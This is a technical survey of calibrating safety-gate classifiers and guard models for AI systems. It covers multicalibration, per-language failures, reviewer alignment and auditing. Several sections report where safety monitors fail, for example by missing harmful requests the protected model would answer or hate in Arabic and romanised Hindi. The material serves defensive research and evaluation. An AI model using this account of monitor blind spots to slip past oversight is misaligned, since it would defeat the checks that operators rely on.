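The number of cases needed for recalibration no longer depends on the number of features if operators choose probabilistically instead of always taking the action with the lowest predicted loss. Tang and colleagues assume that an operator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(−β · predicted loss), where a larger β means a stronger preference for low-loss actions. Recalibration then takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ cases, compared with 1/ε⁶ for their adaptation of Zhao and colleagues' algorithm.

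Because of this randomness, a safety gate can choose the action with the higher predicted loss. With β = 100 and losses on a scale from 0 to 1, a gate that predicts a loss of 0.05 for allowing a request and 0.01 for refusing it would still allow it 1.8% of the time. Increasing β makes this rarer, but the number of cases sufficient for an audit grows with the fourth power of β.

### When two calibrated models disagree

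Decision calibration does not ensure that two models lead to the same action. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) constructs two decision-calibrated models that lead to different actions in a substantial share of cases. The following example adapts that construction and uses a threshold of 0.5.

| Type of request | Number | True rate of harm | Model 1 | Model 2 |
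|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| B | 100 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| C | 100 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| D | 400 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate. Model 1 lets type B through and model 2 lets type C through, so each misses 90 harmful requests that the other stops. No test of one model's scores alone would reveal this. An operator with both models could catch all 180 by flagging every request that either model flags.

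Making two models agree on their probabilities can make decisions worse. Du and colleagues examine Reconcile, an earlier method that corrects two models where their predictions differ. Suppose there are two equally common types of request, one always harmless and the other always harmful. The first model scores the harmless type 0.4 and the harmful type 0.2, while the second scores them 0.6 and 0.4. Reconcile can change the first model's scores to match the second's, which reduces the first model's squared error from 0.40 to 0.36. But with a decision threshold of τ = 0.5, the first model now gets every request wrong instead of half of them.

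Du and colleagues' own algorithm, ReDCal, finds cases where the two models' predictions lead to different actions and at least one model predicts a clear difference in loss between those actions. It compares each model's predicted difference with the real one, corrects the model that is further off, and then applies decision calibration within those cases. It repeats these steps until such disagreements are rare. The squared error falls, and the loss from decisions can rise only by a small amount that the operator sets in advance.

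ReDCal was tested on pairs of image classifiers for ImageNet and for skin lesions, again with partly random losses. On held-out images, it led to lower decision losses than Reconcile did, although Reconcile reduced squared error more. Running ReDCal after ordinary decision calibration reduced decision losses further.

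## When must the score be calibrated within groups?

A score can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for every group of users. Suppose a gate handles 10,000 requests in each of two languages, A and B, and scores every request 0.008. In language A, 1.5% of requests are harmful, and in language B, 0.1% are. Across both languages, 160 of the 20,000 requests (0.8%) are harmful, so the score is perfectly calibrated overall. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, τ is 0.01, so the gate lets every request through.

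| Language | True rate | Harmful requests | Cost of allowing all | Cost of flagging all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.015 | 150 | 14,850 | 9,850 |
| B | 0.001 | 10 | 990 | 9,990 |

Flagging every request in language A would reduce the total loss by 5,000, but only a rule that uses the language as well as the score can do this. The total loss of 15,840 exactly matches the total predicted from the scores, and no rule that uses only the score does better, since flagging all 20,000 requests would give a loss of 19,840.

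As with overall calibration, an error matters only if it changes a decision, so calibration within groups matters most when a group's true rate could be on the other side of the threshold from its score.

Ordinary recalibration can't fix this because, as *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) explains, it uses only the score. It would still give all 20,000 requests the same score.

According to *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), systems whose thresholds were validated only in English make much less reliable decisions for speakers of lower-resource languages, with no warning. Groups can also depend on what a text mentions. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes classifiers that treat the mention of a protected group as a sign of toxicity, because hate speech often contains such mentions. These classifiers therefore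 flag neutral and anti-racist posts that mention such groups. Sending doubtful cases to reviewers protects these posts only if the classifier's confidence is as informative for them as for other posts.

If the groups are known and don't overlap, an operator can recalibrate each one separately. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) does this for multilingual models, with one recalibrator per language. In the example, this would raise the score to 0.015 in language A and lower it to 0.001 in language B. Overlapping groups are harder to recalibrate, because a biology question in language A belongs to two groups whose recalibrators might give it different scores.

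### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define two guarantees that allow groups to overlap. For a stated collection of groups and a tolerance α, they require:

- Multiaccuracy: |E[y − p | G]| ≤ α for every group G.
- Multicalibration: |E[y − p | G, p = v]| ≤ α for every group G and every score v.

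Their definition of multicalibration exempts up to a fraction α of each group, since some scores are too rare to check.

Multiaccuracy would reveal the error in the two-language example, but unlike multicalibration, it allows errors that cancel out between different scores in the same group. Suppose half the requests in language A score 0.002 and 1.2% of them are harmful, while the other half score 0.018 and 0.8% are harmful. The average score and the overall harm rate are both 0.01. With τ = 0.01, the gate makes the wrong decision on both halves, which adds 2,000 to the cost.

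Multicalibration also protects an operator whose rule depends on the group as well as the score. If the rate of harm among requests that score v is v in every group, the same action minimizes expected loss at that score in every group, so the operator gains nothing by setting a separate threshold for each language.

Real scores satisfy this only approximately. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, use a version of multicalibration that suits gates, because it limits the error on every interval of scores within every group:

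|E[(y − p) · 1{x ∈ G} · 1{p ∈ I}]| ≤ α for every group G and interval I.

This is the cutoff calibration error restricted to a group. As with a single threshold, changing τ within the group can reduce the loss per request by at most this error, with losses scaled so that a false alarm has loss τ and a miss has loss 1 − τ. In the two-language example, the error for language A is 0.5 × 0.007 = 0.0035, and the possible reduction is 5,000/(100 × 20,000) = 0.0025.

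The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. Suppose half the requests in each language are about biology, every request scores 0.008, and the true rates are as follows.

| | Biology | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Language A | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| Language B | 0.001 | 0.015 |

The score is calibrated within both languages and within both topics, but it is wrong for all four combinations. To detect the error, the operator would have to add a combination, such as biology requests in language A, to the collection.

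### The correction algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm for achieving multicalibration. It rounds the scores to a grid and then repeats three steps:

1. For each group and each score on the grid, compute the average of y − p over the labelled cases, skipping combinations with too few cases.
2. If every average is within the tolerance, stop.
3. Otherwise, choose a group and score where the average is too large, and add that average to the scores of those cases.

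Suppose there are three sets of 1,000 requests, all scored 0.10, and the collection contains two overlapping groups: language A and biology.

| Requests | True rate | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A, biology | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Language A, other topics | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Language B, biology | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

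The average rate in language A is 0.20, so the first correction raises all the scores in that language by 0.10. This makes the previously correct scores for the language's other topics wrong. The second correction applies to biology requests that now score 0.20, and the third to requests in language A that still score 0.20. All the scores are then correct.

Like the decision calibration algorithm, the process ends because each correction reduces the average squared error. If a correction adds d to a case's score, its squared error falls by 2d(y − p) − d². Since y − p averages d over the corrected cases, the average reduction is 2d² − d² = d². If these cases make up a share w of all cases, the overall squared error falls by w · d². In the table, the three reductions are 0.0067, 0.0033 and 0.0033. The algorithm makes a correction only when the gap and the share are both large enough, so each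 reduction has a minimum size.

To score a live request, the system must identify which groups the request belongs to and apply the stored corrections in their original order. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) implements this with a list of updates, which the original pseudocode did not include. At the tolerance of 0.01 used in its experiments, the algorithm would leave the two-language example unchanged, because the gap in each language is only 0.007. A gate with τ = 0.01 therefore needs a much smaller tolerance, as well as a fine grid.

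### Why small groups cause overfitting

A finer grid and more groups leave fewer labelled cases for each correction. Suppose an operator has 500 labelled requests in language A, where the true rate of harmful requests is 1.5%. There is a 13% chance that fewer than five of the 500 are harmful. The corrected score would then be below 0.01, and the gate would still let every request through. With only 100 labelled requests, there is a 22% chance that none is harmful, and the algorithm would then set the score to zero.

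Searching many groups makes this worse, because the largest gaps in a sample are often partly due to chance. The algorithm also uses the same labelled cases repeatedly, and each correction changes which cases it groups together next. The amount of data needed can therefore grow faster than for plain calibration as the tolerance ε shrinks. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) gives a rate of about 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for plain calibration.

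*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) proposes several remedies. Its algorithm corrects all cases in a group that score above or below some value, instead of only those with one exact score, so each correction uses more data. It fits a line to the logits of those cases instead of adding a constant. It stops when the squared error on separate validation data no longer falls, or when the next correction would apply to too few cases.

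### Multicalibrated confidence for language models

Detommaso and colleagues used this algorithm to estimate the probability that a language model's answer is correct. Their initial score was the probability a model gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was right. Questions don't come with ready-made groups, so they tried two ways of forming them. They clustered the prompts by meaning, using numerical representations of the text. Separately, they asked a model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it was ambiguous or concerned mathematics.

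The table shows the average squared error on two sets of questions. Linear scaling is a form of Platt scaling fitted to minimise squared error.

| Method | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.305 | 0.476 |
| Linear scaling, no groups | 0.228 | 0.204 |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 0.252 | 0.305 |
| Algorithm with the remedies | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| Multiaccuracy only | 0.224 | 0.205 |

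The original algorithm did worse than linear scaling on both sets, which the paper attributes to overfitting. With the remedies, it did slightly better than linear scaling, but that method, which uses no groups, had already achieved most of the improvement over the initial scores. Results were similar for calibration within subjects. On law questions, the average squared calibration gap fell from 0.126 to 0.0085 with the improved algorithm and to 0.0096 with linear scaling.

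Later work shows that the choice of groups can matter more. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examined answers by the model Qwen3-8B to computer security questions. A predictor multicalibrated by topic gave some of these answers between 70% and 80% confidence. Its average confidence in them was 76.1%, and 74.7% were correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the model's written reasoning included several plausible options, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

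Fedorova and colleagues therefore grouped answers by topic and by features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. They used another language model to label these features. On four question sets, this reduced squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone, while calibration within topics stayed about the same. Squared error also fell when they applied the method to detecting unsafe responses. The method can work even if the reasoning doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer, as long as the reasoning's features predict the confidence score's errors.

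When a gate screens for harmful requests, attackers can also choose prompts that receive misleadingly low scores. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees apply only to prompts like those used for calibration, not to adversarial ones.

### Multicalibration at Meta

Tax and colleagues' system, MCGrad, searches for groups where the score is wrong, so the operator can specify features, such as a user's age and country, instead of listing the groups. MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds many small trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones.

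The trees also take the existing score as an input, so a branch can isolate requests in language A that score between 0.005 and 0.01 and change their logits. This can create errors at the new scores, so MCGrad uses those scores as inputs to another round of trees. It stops before a round that would increase log loss on validation data. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the original scores unchanged.

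Log loss suits this purpose when harm is rare. Correcting both languages in the opening example would reduce squared error by only 0.6% but log loss by 8%, so the improvement is easier to notice in log loss.

MCGrad requires the sum of p(1 − p) over the training cases in each final branch to be at least 20, where p is a case's score. A branch needs about 80 cases if their scores are near 0.5, but about 2,500 if they are near 0.008. This prevents overfitting, such as setting a score near zero because a small sample happened to contain no harmful requests. But a language with only a few hundred labelled requests with scores near 0.008 can't get its own correction in that range.

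Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. In live tests on 27 models, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24, and Meta adopted it for those. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model identifies positive cases, also rose on 24. Platt scaling doesn't normally change the order of scores, so MCGrad must have gained useful information from the features. These results show that the models' predictions improved, but not that every group became well calibrated.

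On another platform, MCGrad reduced ECE for 86% of 120 models, but ECE rose by at least 7.6% for the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues checked some of the models that got worse and found that engineers had set up the data incorrectly for most of them, for example by drawing training and test sets from different populations.

### When ordinary training may be enough

If a group's average outcome at some score differs from that score, correcting the score for that group would reduce the model's loss. A large neural network trained to minimise loss might therefore already have made the correction. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this argument. But Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) point out in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that such results assume perfect loss minimisation and don't establish for which groups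 a particular network is calibrated.

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 45,000 runs of multicalibration algorithms on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 groups in each. For simple neural networks on tabular data, multicalibration generally did not significantly reduce the calibration error of the worst group. For larger text and image models, the original multicalibration algorithm reduced that error in five of six cases.

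The table shows two of those cases. Civil Comments is a set of online comments labelled for toxicity and grouped by the identities they mention. Amazon Polarity contains product reviews labelled as positive or negative. The error is a version of ECE that smooths over nearby scores instead of sorting them into bins.

| Method | Worst-group error, Civil Comments | Worst-group error, Amazon Polarity |
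|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.060 | 0.094 |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.032 | 0.078 |

Isotonic regression does not use the groups, yet it did best on Civil Comments. This can happen when a model makes similar errors in every group, so one correction helps them all. A single correction can't help both groups in the two-language example, where the scores are too low in one language and too high in the other. On Amazon Polarity, multicalibration helped the worst group most, but accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%. One reason for such losses is that multicalibration needs labelled data that could otherwise have trained the model.

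Later results also vary. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports an experiment on celebrity photographs in which multicalibration left the worst group's ECE at 0.034, while temperature scaling raised it to 0.048. Each figure varied by about 0.01 between training runs.

Tax and colleagues obtained larger gains using the groups from Hansen and colleagues' study. MCGrad reduced an error measure for the worst group by 54% on average, compared with 36% for the original algorithm and 16% for isotonic regression. But the uncorrected scores came from logistic regression, a simpler model, so these gains don't contradict the finding that neural networks on tabular data often need no correction.

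Globus-Harris and Livni Navon respond to Hansen and colleagues by asking whether the weakness lies in the older algorithms, which round the scores after every correction and need enough cases at each rounded score. They prove that a method like MCGrad needs to round only once, at the end. If its trees can adjust a whole group, the result is multiaccurate. If they can also restrict an adjustment to a range of scores, the rounded result is multicalibrated. Rounding once doesn't necessarily reduce the data needed, because trees that can make more specific adjustments need more data.

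Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first and checking whether the worst group's error is acceptably low. A gate with τ = 0.01 needs a much lower error than these experiments achieved. The lowest worst-group error on Civil Comments was 0.032, more than three times τ, and a gap of only 0.007 caused the wrong decision in language A. The operator therefore also needs to compare scores with outcomes near τ in each group.

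## Which groups matter most for a safety gate?

No operator can check every possible group, but the cost of getting each one wrong gives an order of priority. As in the bound on regret, the wrong choice costs an extra |r − τ| per case when the two costs add up to one, where r is the fraction of cases that are harmful. For a group of n cases that the gate treats the same way, this becomes, in real costs,

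excess cost = n × |r − τ| × (c_false alarm + c_miss).

In the two-language example, the gate wrongly lets language A through, which adds 10,000 × 0.005 × 100 = 5,000. Language B adds nothing because its score and true rate are both below τ, even though the score is eight times the true rate.

A small group far from the threshold can matter more than a large one close to it. If the gate lets through 200 requests and half are harmful, the excess loss is 200 × 0.49 × 100 = 9,800. That is almost twice the figure for language A, which has 50 times as many requests.

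With τ = 0.01, a group's true rate can be at most 0.01 below the threshold but up to 0.99 above it. Wrongly flagging a group therefore causes a loss of at most 1 per request, while wrongly letting it through can cause a loss of up to 99. An operator with such a low threshold should look first at the cases the gate lets through.

If the gate flags part of a group and allows the rest, the formula applies to each part separately. The number n has to come from live traffic, because a benchmark doesn't show how common a group is among real users.

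### Language and dialect

Language is a strong candidate. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, all open, in eleven languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the test cases, which included hateful statements without slurs or profanity and harmless statements that resembled hate, such as posts quoting an insult to condemn it.

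The researchers measured how often each system scored a hateful case above a harmless one. They compared this with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, the average of the share of hateful cases a speaker recognised and the share of harmless cases the speaker cleared. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than the speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless cases hateful.

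The table shows some results for Qwen3Guard-8B, the larger of two guards from the same family.

| Language | Harmless cases flagged | Hateful cases missed | Hateful outscores harmless | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 84% | 99% |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 77% | 95% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 59% | 86% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 54% | 92% |

If an audit reported only false alarms, the guard would appear to treat Hindi speakers best, although it misses more than three quarters of the hate in their language. The keyword list would be even more misleading, because it flags no harmless Hindi cases but misses every hateful one, as its Hindi entries are in a different script.

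A more capable guard helped the worst-served languages only slightly. Across nine languages, the larger Qwen3Guard ranked cases correctly 81% of the time on average, compared with 65% for the smaller one. In Arabic the figure rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%.

Recalibrating each language separately would not fix this. When a guard's ranking is barely better than chance, calibrated scores are all close to the language's overall rate of harm, so the gate flags nearly everything or nearly nothing. The toxicity classifier ranks cases this poorly in most languages. Its typical score for harmless cases ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese, so with τ = 0.5 the language largely determined whether its errors were missed harms or false alarms. Recalibration could change the mix of errors, but to reduce both kinds, the operator would need a better model or reviewers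 who speak the language.

The three researchers work for or advise a company that develops moderation systems, but they did not test its products. They also used the guards for a purpose other than screening requests to AI models, which is what the guards are designed to do. On the other hand, the eleven languages do not include any of those with the least training data, where results could be worse.

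Labels can also be biased against a dialect. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and others, in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to call tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators were less likely to label it offensive. A score calibrated to the original labels would reproduce their bias, even if it were calibrated within the dialect.

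*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* measures how much less reliable confidence thresholds chosen in English are in other languages, using 25 models that give a probability for each possible decision. On matched questions in 13 other languages, accuracy averaged 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. A threshold at which 95% of accepted answers were right in English gave 90% in Tamil. Choosing a threshold for each language with 200 labelled items brought average accuracy among accepted answers back to 94.7%. But reaching 95% meant accepting only 60% of answers in Tamil, compared with 85% in English, which would send many more Tamil cases to reviewers.

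In the same study, accuracy fell by 4.1 points on human translations but by only 0.6 on translations by a language model. An operator who machine-translates an English test set could therefore miss most of the drop in accuracy.

Guards built for many languages can miss far fewer harmful responses. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its 17-language guard missed 7.5% of them, compared with 31.7% for the base guard. Its average F1 of 83% implies that roughly a quarter of its flags were wrong, so an operator would still need to check for false alarms in each language.

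A guard model can perform much worse on difficult requests than on simple ones. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote test requests based on the AI regulations of 13 jurisdictions. On simple requests, Qwen3Guard-8B caught 44% of violations and flagged 6% of permitted requests. On harder requests set in a local context, it caught 4% of violations and flagged almost no permitted requests. The guard had not seen the local rules, so part of the shortfall reflects differences between those rules and its own policy.

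Some language will always rank last, even if a guard works equally well in all of them. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that with ten languages, 100 cases per language and a true error rate of 10% in each, the best and worst measured rates would differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. They recommend comparing the observed gap with the gap expected by chance.

### Requests the main model would answer

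A gate in front of a language model is not the only safeguard, since the model may refuse a harmful request itself. Missing a request that the model refuses does little harm, whereas missing one that it answers can do the full harm. If the model would answer a fraction a of the harmful requests in a group, the expected cost of a miss is a · c_miss, and the threshold becomes

τ = c_false alarm / (c_false alarm + a · c_miss).

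With c_miss = 99 and c_false alarm = 1, the threshold is 0.01 if the model always answers (a = 1) and about 0.09 if it answers a tenth of the time (a = 0.1). Users can repeat a request, so a should be the probability that at least one attempt succeeds.

The usual measure of a guard is the share of harmful requests it catches, including those the model would have refused anyway. A model might refuse 900 of 1,000 harmful requests on its own and answer the other 100. A guard that catches 90% of the first group and 30% of the second catches 84% of all the requests, but it prevents only 30% of the harmful answers.

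*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found this pattern in all seven monitors tested. The study used several versions of 647 harmful requests and sampled eight responses to each from Gemma-4-31B. A request counted as answered if at least one response complied. Each monitor's threshold flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chats. The table shows the share of requests each monitor caught in the version the model answered most often.

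| Monitor | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

The first four monitors read the text of the request, and the last three read the main model's activations. Across all versions, monitors caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. The pattern held in every harm category. Most monitors still ranked harmful requests above ordinary chats more than 85% of the time, so their overall ranking did not show this weakness.

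With thresholds low enough to flag 10% of ordinary chats, the text guards still caught refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones on average. Combining two monitors rarely helped, because they tended to miss the same requests as each other and the main model.

After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on a wider range of harmful and harmless examples, it caught 89% of the answered requests in a held-out test, up from 24%, but it also flagged 9.4% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, up from 0.4%. A variant trained to limit these false alarms flagged 4.8% of such harmless requests and caught 88% of the answered requests. The main results also held for a second model, Qwen3-32B, but the study covers only single requests in English.

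Given these results, the requests that the model answers are the first group to check in any gate that protects a language model. A gate that screens requests can't predict with certainty which ones the model will answer, but an auditor can find out by running the model on labelled requests. The operator could then define the bad outcome as a harmful answer and recalibrate the score to predict that, but would have to update the labels whenever the protected model changed. The operator could instead screen the responses, as *HaloGuard 2.0* does, and treat refusals as safe.

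A guard and the model behind it may be weakest in different languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English. Those 22 included all 16 Grok configurations, whereas GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. An operator therefore needs to measure what share of harmful requests the particular model behind the gate answers in each language.

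### The reviewer's own confidence

A human reviewer often forms an opinion of a case before looking at the score. Cases where the reviewer is equally confident also form a group, and the score can be miscalibrated within that group. Suppose there are 2,000 items and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so the decision threshold τ is 0.1.

| Score | Reviewer's first impression | Items | Harmful | True rate | Best action |
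|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Unconcerned | 900 | 5 | 0.006 | Allow |
| 0.02 | Concerned | 100 | 15 | 0.15 | Remove |
| 0.08 | Unconcerned | 500 | 40 | 0.08 | Allow |
| 0.08 | Concerned | 500 | 40 | 0.08 | Allow |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 2% of the 1,000 items that score 0.02 and 8% of the 1,000 that score 0.08 are harmful. The reviewer's concern is also informative, because 9% of the items that concern the reviewer are harmful, compared with 3% of the rest. Yet among the items that concern the reviewer, the reviewer should remove those that score 0.02 and allow those that score 0.08. This could happen if concern about the 0.08 items came from the same wording that raised their score, while concern about the 0.02 items came from context the model couldn't see.

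Few reviewers would discover such a rule. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational reviewer who would remove an item at one score would also remove it at a higher score, all else equal. They prove that even with perfectly calibrated scores, every rule of this kind can be worse than the best possible rule. Under a rule of this kind, a concerned reviewer in the example must either allow the 0.02 items, for an excess loss of 100 × 0.05 × 10 = 50, or remove the 0.08 items as well, for an excess loss of 500 × 0.02 × 10 = 100.

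The reviewer needs a property called alignment, which means that the true rate of harm never falls when the score and the reviewer's own confidence that the item is harmful both stay the same or rise. If violations are no larger than α, some rule that follows the scores in the ordinary way has a loss per case at most α · (c_miss + 1.5 · c_false alarm) higher than the best rule's. Multicalibration over the reviewer's levels of confidence is enough to achieve alignment. In the example, it would raise the score of the 100 items that concern the reviewer from 0.02 to 0.15, so the usual threshold of 0.1 would work.

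The tolerance α must be very small when misses are severe. With c_miss = 99, c_false alarm = 1 and α = 0.01, the bound allows an extra loss of about 1 per case, which is as much as the gate could lose by removing everything.

Each case has only one level of reviewer confidence, so the groups don't overlap and the operator can recalibrate each one separately with histogram binning. Reviewers would have to record their confidence before seeing the score. The gate can't use that confidence to decide which cases to send for review, but it can use it to adjust the score it then shows.

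Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the theory on 15,063 predictions by 471 people in the United States. The four tasks were to judge the period of a painting, whether a Reddit post was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed, and whether a person earned more than $50,000. Participants gave their confidence before and after seeing an AI's score. Whatever their initial confidence, they moved further towards "yes" when the score was higher, as the theory assumes.

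People ranked cases better with the AI's help than alone in all four tasks. They did better than the AI alone only in the city task, which had just one violation of alignment. For paintings, the AI alone ranked pairs correctly 86.7% of the time, people alone 72.7%, and people with the AI 82.0%. The evidence is limited because it compares tasks that may differ in other ways, and the researchers advise caution about their conclusions.

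Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later ran a controlled experiment with 703 people (*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, 2025). Participants guessed the colour of a card after seeing part of the pile and then saw a perfectly calibrated AI score. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards participants saw. When the first guess was not the best one, people in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. Multicalibrating the score for the worst-aligned group cut its average alignment error by about two thirds but increased the share of best guesses by only about two percentage points.

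Alignment can also make a good rule easier to learn. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove that with perfect alignment, the best rule is a threshold on the AI's score for each level of human confidence. The reviewer then needs to learn only these thresholds, rather than the best action for every combination of score and confidence. The proof assumes that the reviewer finds out the correct answer after each decision, which often doesn't happen in moderation.

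### Harm category and dual-use work

Harm categories matter partly because mistakes are more serious in some than in others, so each can have its own threshold. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models' safeguards outside English were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against intellectual property violations. Zhang and colleagues found that the prompts with unexpectedly large differences between languages were concentrated in categories of physical harm, such as theft and weapons. An operator should therefore check combinations of language and category, not just each separately.

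Dual-use work is research that could help either legitimate users or attackers. If one in 1,000 virology requests is harmful and a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, the flagging threshold τ is 0.0001. Letting all 1,000 through then has an excess loss of 1,000 × 0.0009 × 10,000 = 9,000, so the gate should flag them even though 999 are legitimate. If blocking a researcher is ten times as bad as blocking an ordinary user, flagging and allowing lead to almost the same loss. A high false-alarm rate among researchers therefore doesn't prove that the score is miscalibrated, and the operator has to estimate how much harm those false alarms do.

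Anthropic's recent actions show both sides of this problem. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company reduced biology fallbacks in August but continued to restrict dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic said it had blocked misuse that could have supported biological weapons. Flagged requests to Fable 5 go to a weaker model, so a false alarm hinders a researcher less than an outright refusal would.

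### When group membership is unknown

A system can often infer language or topic from the text without recording anything about the user, and the inference doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that, in the two-language example, a detector assigns a tenth of the requests in each language to the other. The true rate is then 0.0136 among requests it assigns to A and 0.0024 among those it assigns to B. Flagging only the requests assigned to A reduces the total cost by 10,000 × 0.0036 × 100 = 3,600, which is 72% of the saving with perfect detection. The operator should calibrate within the detected groups, because those are the ones the gate can act on.

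If the detector gives a probability q that a request is in language A, the expected rate of harm is 0.015q + 0.001(1 − q). The gate should flag the request when this rate reaches 0.01, at q of about 0.64. This assumes that q is calibrated and that, within each language, the detector finds the language of harmful requests no harder to identify than that of harmless ones.

Some characteristics, such as ethnicity, may be unlawful or inappropriate to use in a live decision. Where the rules allow it, an operator can still collect this information from volunteers in a separate audit sample and calculate the excess loss for each group. If one group has a high excess loss, the operator can then look for a permitted feature of the text that explains the error, such as a dialect word the model misreads, and correct the score for that feature.

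When even an audit can't record which group a case belongs to, the operator can group cases by meaning, as Detommaso and colleagues did with prompts, and have people check samples from each cluster. These samples should include cases the gate allowed. Sabadin and colleagues warn against treating a lack of flags in a poorly supported language as evidence of no harm, and recommend sending uncertain cases to reviewers who speak that language.

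## What can an auditor test, and what does outcome indistinguishability add?

Each guarantee so far has its own check, such as comparing scores with outcomes above a threshold or within a language. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a single experiment that covers most of these checks. An auditor receives a request labelled "harmful" or "harmless". The label is either the real outcome or a simulated one, drawn at random with the gate score as the probability of "harmful". The score satisfies outcome indistinguishability if the auditor can't tell whether the label is real or simulated.

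Outcome indistinguishability doesn't require knowing the true probability of harm in a single case, which nobody can observe. A long, detailed request may occur only once, and whether it turns out to be harmful or harmless can't show whether 0.3 was the right score. But a collection of outcomes can show that reality differs from what the scores predict.

The auditor has a set of tests, which are programs that output 0 or 1. Let y be the real outcome of request x, and let ỹ be a simulated outcome that is 1 with probability p(x). The score passes with tolerance ε if, for every test A in the set,

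|Pr[A(x, y; p) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε.

A confidence score passes the test if the test outputs 1 equally often for real and simulated outcomes. An output of 1 is not good or bad in itself.

The example gate scored every request 0.008 in two equally common languages, but the true rates of harm were 1.5% in language A and 0.1% in language B. A test that outputs 1 for every harmful request does so 0.8% of the time with both real and simulated labels, so it does not detect the error. A test that outputs 1 only for harmful requests in language A does so with probability 0.5 × 0.015 = 0.0075 for real labels and 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.004 for simulated ones. The difference is 0.0035, so the score passes this test with ε = 0.01 but fails with ε = 0.001.

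A difference of 0.0035 is almost useless for judging one request, but an auditor with 10,000 requests would expect to find 75 harmful ones in language A instead of 40. Dwork and colleagues prove that extra cases can give only limited help to an auditor who can query the score: if no test gains more than ε/m from one case, no test of the same size gains more than ε from m cases together. A tolerance of 0.0001 on single cases therefore limits an auditor with 1,000 cases to a gain of at most 0.1.

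### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues define four versions of the experiment and illustrate them with a medical board that audits five-year survival predictions. An outside auditor of a safety gate would receive the following.

| Access | What the auditor receives |
|---|---|
| None | Requests with real or simulated labels |
| Sample | The gate score of each of these requests as well |
| Query (or "oracle") | Permission to submit any other request and see its score |
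| Code | The gate's full code, including any model weights |

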